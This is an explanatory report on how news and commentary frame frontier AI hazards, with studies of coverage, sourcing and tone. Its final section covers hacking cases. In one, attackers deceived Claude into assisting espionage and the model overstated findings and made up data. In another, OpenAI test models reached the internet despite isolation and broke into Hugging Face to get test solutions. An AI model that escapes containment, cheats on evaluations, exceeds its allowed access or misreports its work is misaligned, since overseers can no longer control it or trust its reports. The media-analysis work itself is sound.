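# How news, podcasts and commentary frame frontier AI risks in hacking, biology, open-weight release and war, and what this does to public understanding

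## What is a frame, and which AI hazards are being framed?

In communication research, framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. Few people read technical reports on artificial intelligence (AI), so most of what the public knows about its dangers comes from journalists, podcast hosts and commentators, who decide what to put first, whom to quote and what to leave out. Their choices matter especially in stories about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Four hazards of these models are now familiar subjects in general news: hacking, biological weapons, the release of models that anyone can download and change, and military use.

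### What a frame does

Researchers who study the news usually start from a definition by the American communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer using a complete frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Not every frame has all four parts, and a single sentence can contain several of them, though many contain none. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

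An invented news item might read, "A software company said on Tuesday that its newest AI model broke into a practice computer network in 11 of 20 attempts. Engineers had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. The model goes on sale next month." This has hardly any frame. The reporter might then add, "Criminals who could never have written such an attack will soon be able to rent one, and security experts want the government to license buyers." The reporter has now defined the problem as a coming crime wave and its cause as people who get hold of a tool beyond their own skill. Calling them "criminals" adds a moral judgement, and licensing buyers is the proposed remedy.

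A second reporter, starting from the same three sentences, might instead add: "Managers approved the sale after watching the model break in, and no law obliges them to pay for what follows." In this version, the problem is a dangerous product, the managers caused it, and they look reckless. The reporter doesn't explicitly propose a remedy, but readers can easily infer one.

Neither reporter has written anything false about the test. But either could cut the sentence about the safeguards to save space, and readers would then assume that paying customers will get a model that behaves as it did in the test. A result's test conditions are the circumstances under which it occurred, here a practice network and disabled safeguards, and they are easy to lose in a short article. Entman thought that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, since people can hardly weigh an interpretation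 they have never encountered.

Entman locates frames in the communicator, the audience and the surrounding culture, as well as in the text. A reader's frame may therefore differ from the article's. Someone who already thinks AI companies are swindlers may read an article that presents an AI risk as a crime wave and see it as a story about companies seeking publicity. Finding a frame in an article doesn't show that it influenced anyone.

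### The same facts, or different ones

Communication scholars use "frame" in two senses. An equivalence frame puts the same facts in different words. An emphasis frame stresses one consideration over others, so two emphasis frames of the same issue differ in content.

The best-known demonstration of an equivalence frame is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The two psychologists asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

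| Programme | Wording | Average outcome | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 live, 400 die | 72% |
| B | one-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 200 live, 400 die | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 live, 400 die | 22% |
| D | one-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die | 200 live, 400 die | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet support for the certain option fell by fifty percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and physicians. They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people value gains and losses from a reference point. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three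 chance of saving 600. Each further death likewise adds a little less pain, so a certain loss of 400 seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600, and people choose the gamble.

An emphasis frame stresses one real consideration over another. Entman cites research by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock on American attitudes to AIDS. When the survey question stressed civil liberties, a majority supported the rights of people with the disease, and when it stressed public health, a majority supported mandatory testing.

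Almost all AI coverage is of this second sort. A headline writer could produce an equivalence frame from the invented item by changing "broke in 11 times out of 20" to "failed 9 times out of 20", and occasionally that happens. But reporters seldom just reword a figure. They work from long documents and interviews, and they have room for only a few facts. The facts that explain a licence for buyers differ from those that explain a lawsuit against managers, so readers of the two versions get different information.

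This matters for any claim that frames change minds. In the disease problem, the new wording adds no information, so the wording itself must change people's choices. With emphasis frames, one version may contain a better argument or a more telling fact, so an apparent framing effect (a difference in opinion between people shown one frame and people shown another frame or none) may be ordinary persuasion. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) calls Entman's definition too loose to have practical value and urges scholars to give up the general label "framing". It adds that a frame should work only on people who already hold a mental pattern that fits it. Researchers who treat every kind of influence as framing will therefore overestimate how widely frames work.

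Others have kept the wide definition. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) adopts Entman's wording and adds four conditions from Cappella and Jamieson to keep it from being too loose. A frame must have recognisable features of concept and language, be common in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be visible to people other than the researcher. The wide definition seems better for describing coverage, because AI stories differ in which facts they select. The objection to it still applies when studying effects, because a reader who grows calmer on learning that engineers had switched the safeguards off has learned something relevant, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

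### How much attention, and who does the explaining

The amount of coverage an issue receives can also influence how important people think it is, whatever the stories contain. This effect is called agenda setting. The founding study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election. It compared the issues they named with the issues in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", if less so in telling them what to think, but conceded that correlations could not prove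 the point. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) came closer to showing such an effect with an experiment. It recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, groups of which published articles on agreed subjects on dates that the researchers had drawn at random. Twitter posts on each broad policy area rose by about 62.7 per cent of a day's normal volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. Posts measure what people discuss in public, which is close to what they think important but not the same. A run of stories about AI and hacking could therefore push hacking up the list of public worries even if every story were reassuring.

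Framing also depends on who has standing. A person or organisation has standing when reporters quote it as a voice entitled to interpret an issue, and not only as a victim or bystander. Entman calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power" because it shows which interests competed to shape the story. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he argues, American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so news reports offered only two remedies, war now or sanctions with war likely later. Journalists did not consider critics who wanted something else newsworthy, so those critics won few followers and politicians felt no pressure to widen the choice. AI developers start with a similar advantage, because a company that finds a hazard in its own model can publish the account of it and offer the expert who explains it. A reporter on deadline who phones only that company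 and a security firm will get the frames those two prefer. Counts of who appears in the coverage can show how often this happens.

### Four hazards

In hacking, an AI model that writes code can also search code for flaws and write programs that exploit them. This could help an attacker work faster or attempt something beyond his own skill. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, so a single test result can be presented as good or bad news.

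In biology, the worry is that a model might help someone make or spread a dangerous germ or toxin by explaining published science or helping to fix laboratory mistakes. The important measure is uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the other means available. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. Readers can't judge uplift from a report that a model "gave dangerous answers" unless the report also includes that comparison.

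Open-weight release differs from both because it is a developer's decision, not a kind of attack. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. Developers who keep the weights private can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it if things go wrong. If the weights are public, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then run and change it, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Users can also study it, adapt it to their own language or trade, and use it without depending on a distant company. Supporters of open release put these benefits first.

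Military use includes software that sorts intelligence reports, systems that propose targets, and weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. People often argue more about who should decide to kill, and whether a developer may refuse to sell to an army, than about what a system can do.

Reporters often work from system cards, especially when covering hacking and biology. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and the safeguards it applies. People disagree about how much to believe these documents partly because they are both evidence and company publications.

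The distinction between misuse and loss of control applies to all four hazards. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, as when a gang uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the wishes of those who run it, as when a model in a test leaves its practice network and breaks into the same hospital's computers unasked. The hospital suffers the same damage in both cases, but checking customers' identities would help only against the gang.

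Fears about biology are almost entirely about misuse. So are most fears about open-weight models, although the phrase "losing control" can be confusing here, because a company that publishes its weights loses control of the model in the everyday sense even if the model does only what its users want. Military use fits the scheme worst. A commander whose system struck exactly what he meant it to strike would reject the word "misuse", and whether a writer uses it will depend on what the writer thinks of the war.

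### The recurring frames

The hazards are topics rather than frames. Graves-Sandriman complains that several published studies of technology news present a list of topics as a list of frames. Existing lists of true frames are rather broad for this report. Graves-Sandriman's own analysis of British news found a Human-Like frame for generative AI and a Revolutionary frame for both generative AI and big data. An earlier scheme for nanotechnology news, by Weaver, Lively and Bimber, has progress, regulation, conflict and generic risk. Both versions of the invented news item would count as "generic risk", although they blame different people. Sorting by cause and remedy gives a finer division, and six frames recur in stories about the four hazards.

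| Frame | Implied cause | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon in the wrong hands | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states get hold of a powerful tool | Restrict access, screen users, pursue offenders |
| Machine out of control | Developers build systems that they cannot reliably steer | Contain such systems, slow down or stop building them |
| Race between nations | A rival country is catching up or pulling ahead | Build faster and deny the rival technology; less often, negotiate limits |
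| Company hype | Firms exaggerate the danger to sell products, attract investors or influence lawmakers | Distrust the claims, demand independent tests |
| Corporate negligence | Firms cut corners on safety under commercial pressure | Regulation, outside audits, legal liability |
| Ordinary tool | Familiar weaknesses, such as unrepaired software or careless users | Usual precautions and existing law |

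The first two frames reflect the distinction between misuse and loss of control. A writer who uses either the company hype or the corporate negligence frame is accusing an AI firm of bad conduct, but a charge of negligence presupposes a real danger, while a charge of hype presupposes that the danger is smaller than the firm claims. Commentators sometimes make both accusations about the same announcement. This is consistent only if the accusations concern different parts of it, for instance that the firm exaggerated what its model can do and also tested it carelessly.

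Writers combine the other frames more easily. "Weapon in the wrong hands" becomes "race between nations" when the hands belong to a foreign government, and the remedy shifts from screening customers to outbuilding the rival. A single phrase can introduce a frame. Entman reports the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another word risks sounding unreliable or going unheard. "AI arms race" may be such a term. A reporter who uses it in passing, perhaps in an article about something else, names a rival and hints at a remedy.

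## How much AI news is about these hazards, and who gets to speak?

Several teams have used content analysis to study AI news from the early 2020s, sorting texts into categories by fixed rules and counting how often each topic or frame appears. Their counts give a fair idea of whom journalists quote and how the tone varies with the speaker. They are much less informative about hacking, biological weapons, open-weight models and war, because most of the teams put these topics in broader categories.

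### How a content analysis works

A research team starts with a sample, often every article from certain outlets and dates that contains a search term such as "artificial intelligence". The team writes a codebook with a definition of each category and rules for doubtful cases, and decides whether to count whole articles or individual statements. Coders then read the texts and assign the categories. For the four hazards, the team would need rules on, for example, whether an article about a drone maker's share price counts as military, or whether a passing mention of hackers in an article's last paragraph makes it a hacking story. Two teams with different rules can get very different totals from the same newspapers.

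Human coders are slow and expensive. A cheaper method is the dictionary, in which software searches for words from a prepared list and labels any article containing "malware", for example, as hacking coverage. The software applies the list consistently, but if the list includes "hack", it will also count advice on "life hacks", and it will miss a break-in described in other words. More recently, researchers have given their categories to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asked it to label each article. A language model handles context better than a word list, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

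Whatever the method, the result is worth little if a second coder would have sorted the articles differently. Teams therefore have several people code the same texts and calculate how often they agree, with a correction for luck. One such measure is Brennan and Prediger's kappa:

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of decisions on which the coders agree and k is the number of categories. Two people choosing at random among ten categories will agree a tenth of the time, which gives a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. If they agree on 73 per cent of decisions, kappa is (0.73 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.70.

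Researchers usually compare a language model's labels with people's labels using the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of articles labelled "hacking" that are about hacking) with recall (the share of all hacking articles that the model found). A model that labels 50 articles as hacking, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 hacking articles has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.62. Even a perfect score shows only that the model sorts articles into the given categories as people would, and those categories may still be too broad for the question.

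### The same newspapers, coded twice

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, shows how much the method can change the answer. The team collected 2,594 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, using one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the United States (the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post*), Britain (the *Guardian* and *Sun*), Germany (*Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild*) and Switzerland (*Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick*). Eleven trained coders found at least one frame in 1,588 of the articles. For each frame they recorded the speaker, listing a journalist when the interpretation was the reporter's own. On a test set of 110 articles, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for the frame and 0.72 for the speaker, which the team considered satisfactory.

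The researchers then tried to get the same information using software. One program picked out named people and organisations that were grammatical subjects of sentences, and two of the researchers sorted these into types of speaker. Another program grouped words that tend to occur together into 100 topics and estimated whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The two researchers used each topic's 15 most typical words to match it to a frame.

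| Speaker | Share according to human coders | Share according to software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Companies and other economic actors | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Civil society (citizens, interest groups, non-scientific experts) | 8.6% | 6–7% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Military and judiciary | 0.7% | 6.2% |

The software ranked politicians far ahead of everyone else because it couldn't distinguish politicians who speak in an article from those who are only mentioned. It also missed most of the journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own articles. Both methods found that the most common frame was "progress", which presents AI as a practical help or a practical danger, but they disagreed about tone. The human coders found mostly the favourable version of the frame, and the software found mostly the unfavourable one. Zai and colleagues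 attribute this to the software's reliance on word combinations without their context. An article about a program that detects tumours or fraud contains many negative words even when the news is good.

The automated analysis found a rather negative debate led by politicians, while the manual analysis found a positive one led by business and science. The manual results are clearly the better guide to standing, since someone can be named in a sentence without getting to interpret anything. The automated tools were of an older type than today's language models, which the researchers think could partly overcome these faults.

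### What share of the news is about misuse?

The largest recent count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They used 40 search terms to find English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Removing press-release sites and other unsuitable sources left 178,172 links, but because of paywalls and dead pages they could collect the text of only 31,252 articles. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad (F1 score 0.82), and summarised any harms. It found at least one harm in 12,385 articles. GPT-4o then sorted the harms into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, with an average F1 score of 0.90. The table gives three of the seven. An article can fall into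 several categories, so the shares overlap.

| Country | Articles reporting a harm | Malicious actors and misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | System safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 31.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 38.0% | 36.8% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 34.6% | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 38.7% | 34.6% | 14.4% |
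| Israel | 266 | 35.0% | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 32.5% | 44.7% | 18.4% |

The percentages are shares of the articles that report a harm, and most of the collected articles didn't report one. The misuse articles in the six countries add up to 4,099, which is 33 per cent of the articles about harm but only 13 per cent of all 31,252. Even the 13 per cent comes from an unusual collection. *Forbes* supplied more of the American articles than any other outlet, and the search terms included "autonomous weapon" and "weapons system" but nothing specific to hacking or biology.

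"Malicious actors and misuse" is also a very wide category. The MIT catalogue divides it into disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Allaham and colleagues publish only the combined total. An article about a student who passes off a chatbot's essay as his own comes under fraud, so it adds as much to that total as an article about an engineered virus.

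Other parts of the four hazards fall into different categories. The catalogue puts AI systems with "dangerous capabilities", such as weapons development and hacking, under system safety. A report that a model can write attack code might therefore go there, together with complaints that chatbots make mistakes. Loss of control is in that category too. An arms race between countries counts as a socioeconomic harm, alongside job losses and the electricity consumption of data centres. Open-weight release has no heading in the catalogue. Three of the six recurring frames (weapon in the wrong hands, machine out of control, race between nations) therefore fall in three different columns of the table, and none of them can be measured from it.

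Zai and colleagues' categories come closer to the distinction between misuse and loss of control, although the category names don't make this obvious. The unfavourable version of the progress frame, called "damage and danger", covers deliberate harm done with AI as well as threats to privacy. The "apocalyptic" version of their "boon and bane" frame covers AI escaping human control or ending humanity. Of the 6,841 frames in their breakdown by speaker, 588 (about 9 per cent) are of the damage-and-danger sort and 277 (4 per cent) are apocalyptic. So loss of human control was already a small part of the coverage before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject. It is impossible to tell how much of the damage-and-danger coverage concerned hacking or weapons.

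*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a third estimate. Three graduate students coded 208 articles that were mainly about AI, published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Agreement between the coders was good, generally above 0.80 on a scale similar to kappa. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Crime, war and security, coded as a single category, appeared in 10 per cent, and a "runaway train" or other unforeseen risk in 9 per cent. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

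The coverage fairly clearly showed more disappointment than hype, though most articles used neither sort of rhetoric. Boasts were often confined to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry. Many articles complained that AI had failed to live up to earlier promises, such as IBM's for its Watson system. But the year studied was a quiet one for AI coverage. The number of AI articles in the three papers had peaked in 2019 and rose sharply again only in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, so the cautious tone belongs to a period that has ended.

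The finding also doesn't help decide whether companies exaggerate the danger of their models. Vicsek and colleagues define hype as extravagantly hopeful claims combined with growing coverage, so a company's announcement of a terrifying new hacking model would not have counted. They suggest that such "doomsday hype" has grown since ChatGPT and deserves its own research.

The three estimates, 13, 9 and 10 per cent, are similar but shouldn't be averaged, because one counts articles about any misuse, another counts frames and the third counts a category that includes ordinary crime. Still, they make it likely that hacking, biology, open-weight models and war were minor subjects in general AI news up to 2024, well behind money, jobs and AI that falls short of expectations. Zai and colleagues also cite a study of American newspapers by Cools, van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, in which ethical frames were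 more common when AI and the military were mentioned together.

More recent evidence comes from collections of news about AI going wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, maintains a monitor of such reports. Since November 2024, language models have used short summaries to sort news events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the resulting material into 14 themes, including a separate one for cyberattacks. It describes themes whose share of the coverage rises, falls, or comes and goes. A theme's share can fall while the number of stories about it grows.

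TIME has also reported that when an AI tool sorted news reports of AI incidents by type of risk, malicious use had grown fastest, to eight times its 2022 level. The growth was mainly in scams and disinformation. A headline writer could easily present it as a surge in hacking and terrorism, but a cloned voice asking a grandmother for money is far more typical of the incidents counted.

All this research predates the hacking incidents of summer 2026 and the September coverage that followed them. The articles Allaham and colleagues analysed stop in October 2024, and the OECD published its analysis in February 2026. The reported shares for hacking and loss of control are therefore probably lower than their shares of the news today.

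### Differences between countries and between left and right

Misuse was the most common of the seven categories in Britain, India, Australia and Israel, while socioeconomic harm was the most common in the United States and South Africa. The differences between countries are statistically significant, but they don't necessarily reflect national characteristics. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 148 of the 206 South African ones, so the figures for those two countries mostly reflect one newsroom each. The British figures draw on 18 outlets and the American figures on 69, which makes them more reliable.

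Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse featured in 43.1 per cent of the articles about harm at right-wing outlets and 36.2 per cent at left-wing outlets. More moderate outlets on both sides had lower shares. Right-wing outlets also gave far more attention than others to discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent, against 24.9 per cent on the left) and less to socioeconomic harm (25.7 against 36.7 per cent).

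The examples that the researchers quote suggest that conservative readers do not hear more about hackers and terrorists. In the right-wing articles, misuse often meant that the government or someone else was making AI "woke" or using it to "push a leftist agenda". Left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories about voter fraud, and very few of their articles mentioned advice to terrorists on biological weapons. The coverage coded as concern about malicious actors was largely each side writing about the other.

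The two sides' difference on system safety matters more for these hazards. Left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots with flimsy safeguards, while right-wing ones concentrated on dangerous capabilities and extinction, including the loss of control over civilisation. But the researchers observed this from reading and give no counts. The right-wing group is also only 5.8 per cent of the American articles, fewer than 500, and over half of these came from *Hot Air* and *NewsBusters*. Fox Business, *Forbes* and *Fortune* are in the right-centre group, whose largest category was socioeconomic harm.

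Other comparisons of left- and right-leaning outlets give mixed results. According to Allaham and colleagues, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's study of British news in 2018 found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including national security, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. Five years later, Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, costs outweighed benefits in 50 per cent of articles in the *Washington Post*, 43 per cent in the *New York Times* and 27 per cent in the more conservative *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* is also a business paper, and the data do not separate the effect of its politics from that of its interest in investment.

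Before these studies, scholars had mostly asked whether AI coverage was hopeful or worried. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found that as American newspapers covered AI more, a larger share of their coverage was negative. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared coverage in the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, so the idea of an AI race between nations was already familiar enough to study before most readers had used a chatbot.

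### Who speaks, and in what tone

In Zai and colleagues' manual coding, journalists themselves supplied 62.6 per cent of the frames, which makes the individual reporter's knowledge of AI important. Of the remaining 2,561 frames, companies and other economic actors supplied 36 per cent, scientists 31 per cent, civil society 23 per cent and politicians 9 per cent. Soldiers and judges together supplied 47, under 2 per cent, so readers in those two years rarely heard the armed forces' own views on AI.

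The top of the ranking is the same in Vicsek and colleagues' sample. Company staff are sources in three quarters of the 208 articles, and activists in eight. The table also gives the share of those articles in which costs or benefits dominated; in the rest, neither did.

| Source quoted in the article | Articles (of 208) | Costs dominant | Benefits dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current company staff | 155 | 30.3% | 51.0% |
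| Experts and researchers outside companies | 134 | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| Government and politicians | 35 | 62.9% | 14.3% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56.3% | 31.3% |
| Activists | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Whether the people quoted were independent of a company made less difference than one might expect because, Vicsek and colleagues explain, many university researchers were talking about systems they were building themselves. The contrast became much sharper when they regrouped the articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the product discussed. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that quoted only people with a stake, and in 12 per cent of those that quoted only others or nobody.

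The subject of a story may partly determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter who has uncovered a scandal will call activists and politicians, while one covering a product launch will call the manufacturer. Even when a company was the only source, 38 per cent of *New York Times* articles emphasised costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure at the *Wall Street Journal* was 7 per cent.

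Zai and colleagues measured the tone of each speaker's own statements. Three of their frames have a favourable and an unfavourable version: progress, boon and bane, and economic consequences. Across the three, the unfavourable share was 15 per cent for economic actors, 22 per cent for journalists, 23 per cent for scientists, 25 per cent for politicians and 39 per cent for civil society. The gap between economic actors and civil society was wider for boon and bane alone. Economic actors chose the apocalyptic "bane" version 13 per cent of the time, and civil society chose it 44 per cent of the time.

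Politicians are mostly favourable towards AI in Zai and colleagues' study, but they appear in mostly critical articles in Vicsek and colleagues' study. Both findings can be right, because a senator may praise AI's promise in an article mainly about the need to regulate it. Zai and colleagues would record the senator's praise, while Vicsek and colleagues would record the article's critical tone. The studies also cover different countries and newspapers.

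News stories also assign responsibility, and not necessarily to the people they quote. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined whom the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* blamed for ethical problems with generative AI and whom they expected to solve them. The newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. That fits the corporate negligence frame, with its demand for regulation, better than a story about criminals. But Lee and Park sorted the effects of AI into cultural, social, economic and political ones, with no separate category for security, so a hacking story could have gone under any of the four.

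These results show that in news from 2020 to 2022, people with a stake in a product mostly praised it, and critics came from outside. That pattern may not hold for the hazards. When a developer reports in a system card that its new model can break into computer networks, the warning comes from the party with a stake in the product. A reporter who follows the usual advice to find an independent voice may then quote a sceptic who thinks the danger is exaggerated, which would make the article more balanced but less alarming.

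## How is AI-enabled hacking presented?

The best-known stories about AI and hacking since late 2025 began with documents from AI companies. Comparing these documents with the coverage shows what reporters kept, what they left out and which words they added.

### A spying campaign "orchestrated" by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had stopped a spying operation that used its programming tool, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". Its operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude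 did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

Anthropic published a full 13-page report and a shorter summary for general readers, which is the version a reporter in a hurry will read. The summary made the AI look more capable or more independent than the full report did in three places. In the full report, the 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of "tactical operations", but in the summary it is a share of "the campaign", which would include choosing the targets. Anthropic admits in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, but says in the summary that this happened only "occasionally". The summary also first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple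 per second".

The trade press went a little further. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) described an operation "powered largely by autonomous AI" and gave only the top of Anthropic's range, "up to 90%". The National CIO Review ran the headline *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic had claimed only that this was the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human intervention, and it had reported an earlier AI-assisted case that summer.

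These headlines also changed the frame. Anthropic usually described the attacker as the one acting, saying that the group "manipulated" Claude or "induced" it to do something. That frame treats Claude as a weapon in the wrong hands, and its remedy is better detection of malicious customers, which Anthropic said it was building. The headlines left out the spies, so readers may picture a machine attacking on its own initiative, although nobody had claimed that Claude acted against its users' wishes.

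How independent Claude was depends on whether one measures the time spent or who made the decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and deciding whether to approve the break-in. Claude accounted for between 86 and 99 per cent of the total time.

Some security researchers doubted the whole account because Anthropic had published so little evidence. The report names no victims, doesn't explain how Anthropic identified the group as Chinese, and omits the technical traces that defenders usually share so others can check their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this, such as protecting the victims. Still, outsiders could not check the claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and because Claude tended to invent results, it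 is hard to know how much of that work was useful. Every headline should have attributed the claims to Anthropic.

### "Too dangerous to release"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted who could use it. Coverage presented it as an AI "too dangerous to release". The phrase is inaccurate because Anthropic did release the model, though only to some users. It also describes a company's decision as if it were a property of the model, and draws attention away from the practical questions of who gets access, on what terms and who checks. Supporters of the restriction could describe the same decision as giving defenders a head start.

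In outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A headline could accurately report either three successes or seven failures, and which is more useful depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the victim shut the attacker out after one failure, the chance would be only 30 per cent.

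Ten attempts are also very few. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so a headline that presents "30 per cent" as a fixed property of the model is overstated. The word "simulated" matters at least as much as the number. A model that completes an attack on a practice network evidently has the skills, but a company whose staff notice and respond to intruders is a different target from a practice network.

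In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, traces this sort of warning to 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced its model GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version as too dangerous. On Thickstun's reading, such announcements openly present the technology as dangerous and imply that it is powerful and deserves investment. The comparison does less to discredit the warning about Mythos, because a government laboratory had tested what Mythos could do. That test can't show whether restricting the model was also good for business.

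### How OpenAI's "security incident" became a rogue AI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An AI agent is a system that carries out a long series of actions after an initial instruction. The company didn't know whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability. Its statement was headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

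OpenAI described the unusual test conditions. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from the public, and told the models to look for advanced ways to break into software. It had also tried to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into it.

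OpenAI's statement, which is still online with its later updates marked, uses neither "rogue" nor "escape". Journalists supplied the word "rogue", and large news outlets attributed it to OpenAI. Satter's Reuters story, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), began by reporting that OpenAI "said" an agent "went rogue". BBC News also attributed the word to OpenAI in its headline, *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched ‘unprecedented’ cyber-attack* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* added that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". The Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) opened by comparing the event to science fiction.

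Satter's story, at least as the South African *Daily Maverick* ran it, doesn't mention that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, making them more likely to hack. It does say they were in "a highly isolated environment", which makes the break-out more impressive. The most vivid images come from Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who compared the models to escape-artist octopuses and to Houdini. People who read only the headline will miss the ordinary-tool frame, which appears in the closing lines, where Matt Suiche, an engineer, said his company already got such results without the latest models.

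Other headlines from the same week framed the incident differently. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, gave the models a motive, cheating on a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was plainer, and the trade site ITPro, in *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, wrote of "a security test gone wrong." By 22 July, TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI’s human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026) had offered the opposite explanation, human error. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, quotes a more alarmed headline, "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

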